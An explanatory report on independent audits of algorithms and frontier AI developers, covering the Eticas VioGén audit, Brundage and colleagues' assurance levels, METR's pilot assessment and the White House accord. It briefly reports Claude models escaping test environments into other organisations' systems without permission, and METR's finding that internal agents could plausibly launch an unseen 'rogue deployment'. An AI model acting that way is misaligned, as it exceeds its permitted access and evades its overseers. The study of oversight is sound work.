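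Two papers from 2022 proposed ways to make auditors more independent. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and three colleagues compared audits of algorithms with those in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that requiring audits would probably not make companies accountable on its own. They wanted a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide what to examine, and a body to oversee the auditors. They also wanted qualified outsiders to have protected access to systems, and bad results to have consequences.

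The other paper, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, came from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings open to review by other experts. They also wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm was making decisions about them, and they wanted auditors to involve the people most at risk and consider reported harms. Like *Outsider Oversight*, the paper supported some form of accreditation for auditors.

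Publishing the findings would make it harder for a company to exaggerate them, as HireVue did with ORCAA's review. Accreditation would still let a company pick the most lenient qualified auditor. A stronger reform would have a regulator choose the auditor and pay the fee, perhaps from a levy on the companies. Birhane and colleagues mention government selection and payment as an option. The regulator could also appoint auditors for a fixed term, so that a company could not drop one for a critical report. But a government could also pick weak auditors, especially to audit its own systems.

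The main reply to these proposals is that cooperation produces better information and faster repairs. Pymetrics let its auditors read the source code, and the audit contract allowed the company to begin fixing faults before publication. Outsiders usually have to wait until a system is in use, and companies can more easily dispute or ignore their results. An auditee may also act on bad results without outside pressure, as Amsterdam did when it ended its welfare pilot.

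This is a good reason to give auditors access, but not to let the auditee control their pay or their report. Gender Shades gave the companies its results early enough for them to start repairs, but no say in whether the researchers published. This was possible because anyone could use the software. An auditor who needs private records has less bargaining power, though a law guaranteeing access would reduce the need to bargain.

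### Auditing without the auditee's consent

When an organisation refuses to cooperate, auditors can still study its system from outside. Under the Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, auditors first learn what the system does and whom it affects, then check what evidence they can legally get. They form alliances with affected people before choosing a method, because those people may be the best source of evidence.

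The guide describes seven methods. Five resemble the designs Sandvig and colleagues listed in 2014 for internet platforms, including automated queries, fake accounts and tests by volunteers. Automated queries and fake accounts may be illegal in some places or break a platform's terms of service, and volunteers may not be typical users. Auditors can also compare a system's predictions with what actually happened, or interview the people it affects.

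Eticas combined such a comparison with interviews to audit VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report gender-based violence. Its score helps determine what protection a woman receives. Eticas asked Spain's interior ministry for information and meetings, but the ministry did not act on the requests. Without the full database, Eticas used a public record of homicides that included women killed by their partners. It also hired a representative of the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, to help interview 31 women whom VioGén had assessed.

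Eticas Foundation reports that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it, and that the system seemed to fit its risk levels to the limited number of officers. The assessment of extreme cases appeared to disadvantage women without children. Officers raised the system's score in just 5% of cases, which Eticas saw as a possible sign of bias, though it is unclear from this figure alone whether they trusted the score too much or had good reason to agree with it.

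The homicide records can also make VioGén's risk score look less accurate than it is. Suppose VioGén assesses 100,000 women, rates 90,000 of them low risk and 10,000 high risk, and 40 are later killed, 30 from the low-risk group and ten from the high-risk group. The system would have rated three-quarters of the victims low risk, but the death rate would be one in 3,000 for the low-risk group and one in 1,000 for the high-risk group, so the score would have identified women in greater danger. These rates might even understate its accuracy, because women with high scores received more protection, which may have saved some of them.

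An auditor with only the homicide records can count the deaths that followed a low score, and each of those cases deserves investigation. To judge how well the system works overall, the auditor would also need the scores of the women who survived and records of how the police protected them. Eticas asked the ministry for access before beginning its own audit, and its account of the case does not mention changes to VioGén afterwards.

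## How are audits of frontier AI developers being set up?

Eticas had to audit VioGén from outside because Spain's interior ministry did not share its records. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models similarly control much of the evidence an auditor could use. Anyone can test the products they sell, but only the companies can show an auditor the models they keep for their own staff, the results of their internal tests, or how they decided that a model was safe to release.

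In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI was founded on the idea that AI companies should not evaluate themselves. The Decoder reported that the non-profit raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

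That month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described what such audits could look like. Its 48 authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Some work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against their failures, and these organisations could gain if audits became common.

### Why audit the whole company?

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but not broader changes such as AI's effect on the economy.

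The paper's main argument for auditing the company is that an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor examines a well-behaved public chatbot and misses an internal model with wider permissions.
- The developer relaxes a filter or adds a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
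- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but contributes to harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps.
- The public product is secure but the developer stores the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. An auditor who looked only at released products could have missed all of these.

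Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three things together: a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters partly because records of how a company used its computers can reveal a large model it had not mentioned.

### Sensitive access and findings that expire

Developers have good reasons to protect model weights and security plans. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, as companies already do when a potential buyer inspects confidential records. The test environment should also keep the developer from seeing the auditor's tests, because the developer could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides in this way, but only on small systems that were not in use.

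If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what was withheld and reflect this in the audit opinion. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer often benefits from keeping its records private.

The paper also proposes different schedules for different parts of the audit. Auditors might review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, since these change slowly. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor for changes in settings and behaviour. Auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, a finding that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons might hold only while a particular filter is switched on.

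### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit can justify. At each higher level, the auditor checks more directly and relies less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor must still trust | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information and interviews | Most of what the company tells the auditor | January 2026 |
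| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months or longer; part of the models' inner workings, test logs, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
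| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware itself | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable when they wrote. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They admit that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Their dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment and are little more than guesses, since they elsewhere call AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

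Only the top two levels aim to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues borrow from how arms control treaties are verified, because they think the United States and China might one day need to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

By their very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, about three to six times what pymetrics paid Northeastern University. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and the higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. At AAL-3 and above, somebody other than the auditee would have to pay.

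### One safety claim at two levels

Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any model that solves 20% or more of a set of 50 hacking tasks. The developer announces that its new model solved four of them, or 8%, and releases the model.

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks querying the model, with the safety filters on and then off, and runs a private set of tests. The auditor also interviews a few employees and reads the developer's summary, which repeats the 8% figure. The auditor finds nothing alarming and reports no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The report is accurate, but the auditor has not checked where the 8% came from.

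An AAL-2 auditor spends several months on the same claim, repeats some of the developer's tests and asks for the logs. According to the logs, the developer ran the 50 tasks four times with different settings, and the model solved 4, 7, 9 and 13 of them. The last result, 26%, is above the limit. The auditor then reads the release records and interviews the people who approved the release to find out whether they had seen all four results. The auditor concludes in the report that the developer broke its own rule.

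If every run had stayed below 20%, the AAL-2 auditor could have given a more useful positive opinion than the AAL-1 auditor, confirming both the test results and the decision to release. Either auditor might still miss a stronger model that only the developer's staff used. An AAL-3 auditor, with access to every model and continuous records of computer use, would be much more likely to find it.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

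Most outside testers fell far short of AAL-2 in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, most had no more access than ordinary users, and those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts. Developers describe outside tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, but sometimes leave out the methods or even the tester's name, so readers cannot judge how independent or thorough those tests were.

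Some trials went further. METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI, in what Brundage and colleagues consider one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic wrote the assessment and METR checked it, much as the auditor does in BABL AI's criterion audit. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. A rival has the expertise to find faults, but it may hesitate to criticise a company that is about to publish findings about it in return.

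Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is some of the better evidence that outside testing has changed frontier models, but it concerns individual models, not how a company operates.

METR then ran a broader pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

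According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and saw private information, such as how staff used the models. The companies also let METR read the models' chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers (METR, 2026). METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. This finding is about what the agents might have been able to do and is not evidence that any of them did it.

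METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the public report. Pymetrics had a similar right to remove trade secrets from its audit. As a useful safeguard, METR stated that the public report omitted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they at least know that an independent party has seen the missing material.

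The pilot does not fully match any one assurance level. It examined how companies use AI internally, which goes beyond a typical AAL-1 audit of one system. But it covered only one kind of risk over four weeks, while an AAL-2 audit might cover several risks over months.

METR takes no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies therefore can't use a fee to pressure METR, but they could still respond to a critical report by refusing access next time. Eight of the 11 model evaluations on METR's list from 2025 and 2026 involved the developer. The other three examined Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could evaluate without permission because anyone can download their weights.

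METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, and has proposed that developers work with METR regularly. It wants to learn what incidents inside a company reveal about the company's models, whether agents could do serious harm there without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

At its launch, AVERI had plans for pilot audits but saw itself mainly as a research institute that would help others audit, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*.

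### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The two-page document commits the companies to four layers of checks, which Mascellino summarises:

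1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

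These layers cover the company's procedures as well as its models, so the accord is closer to the organisation-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues proposed than to a test of one chatbot. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, are not among the six signatories.

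The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed a schedule. By then SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had taken its place on the list. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
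| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who signs a contract in December has to agree on a scope and a price without knowing what those standards will require. If the company then asks the auditor to help write them, the auditor will later judge its own work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids this for bodies that certify companies' management systems, but the accord has no such rule.

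Hiring the auditor early could also help, because auditors can warn a company that a planned standard is too vague to check, and the wording is easier to fix before an audit than after a failed one. Auditing against a standard the auditor helped write creates a conflict of interest, which a company could avoid by hiring one firm for advice and another for the audit. While standards are being developed, auditors can start with the safety policies that most of these companies have already published.

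A bigger weakness may be that each company can set its own minimum standards, so six companies could pass six different audits. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but the December schedule has no date for finishing them.

### What the accord leaves open

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, checks controls it helped to design and issues a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole system, as some readers probably did with HireVue's press release.

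Under the four layers, the auditor reports findings to a board committee, and publication is not included. The layers do not specify a level of assurance, what access the auditor should get, or how often to repeat the audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditor's task is slightly unclear. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The December commitment is to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could do the first job largely by reviewing records and repeating some of the company's tests. The second job seems to call for ongoing tests of the models themselves, which would require different skills and much more access.

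Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships and have other experts review the quality of the audits. Desai also argues that technical testers and traditional auditors each lack some of the skills needed. Testers may not know how to examine a company's governance, and auditors may not know how to test a model.

In his commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan also calls for rules for auditors. He argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

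Both critics have a commercial interest in the outcome. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and Sullivan is a vice-president at A-LIGN, whose services include ISO/IEC 42001 audits, according to A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan*. Strict accreditation rules would suit established firms like theirs and could exclude small technical groups that know more about frontier models. But anyone can confirm their basic complaint by reading the accord, and New York's experience suggests that it matters, because employers there had their own departments carry out "independent" audits.

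In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

### The case for starting voluntarily

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would do. A voluntary scheme can begin before lawmakers agree on the details, and Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation when the companies signed. Auditors could also learn from the first audits which records they need and how companies can share them safely, and legislators could then write more realistic rules. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

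Brundage and colleagues likewise expect early habits of access and disclosure to influence later regulation. They want private auditors to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Public bodies would set the rules and punish negligent auditors. The Decoder reported that customers and insurers could also push developers towards audits without a law requiring them. For example, an insurer might charge less to cover a business that builds on an audited model.

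The argument depends on the first audits producing information that others can use. If only the boards see the reports, legislators will learn as little from them as standards committees learned from the private results of Singapore's pilot. Voluntary schemes also put careful companies at a disadvantage, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, because a rival can skip the audit, save the money and still claim to be safe. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

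### What the law requires

US states have gone further than Congress, though mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. It does not require them to hire an auditor. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits.

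*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two proposals for federal rules released in June 2026. One was a blueprint from OpenAI, and the other was a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it lets them do the testing themselves. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Since August 2026, the Act has also let the European Commission evaluate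 a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The EU code also covers more kinds of harm than California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence. The two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms.

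The Digital Services Act will require a yearly audit of ChatGPT. The audit will cover OpenAI's duties on matters such as illegal content and risks to users, but not how the company trains its models, protects their weights or uses them internally.
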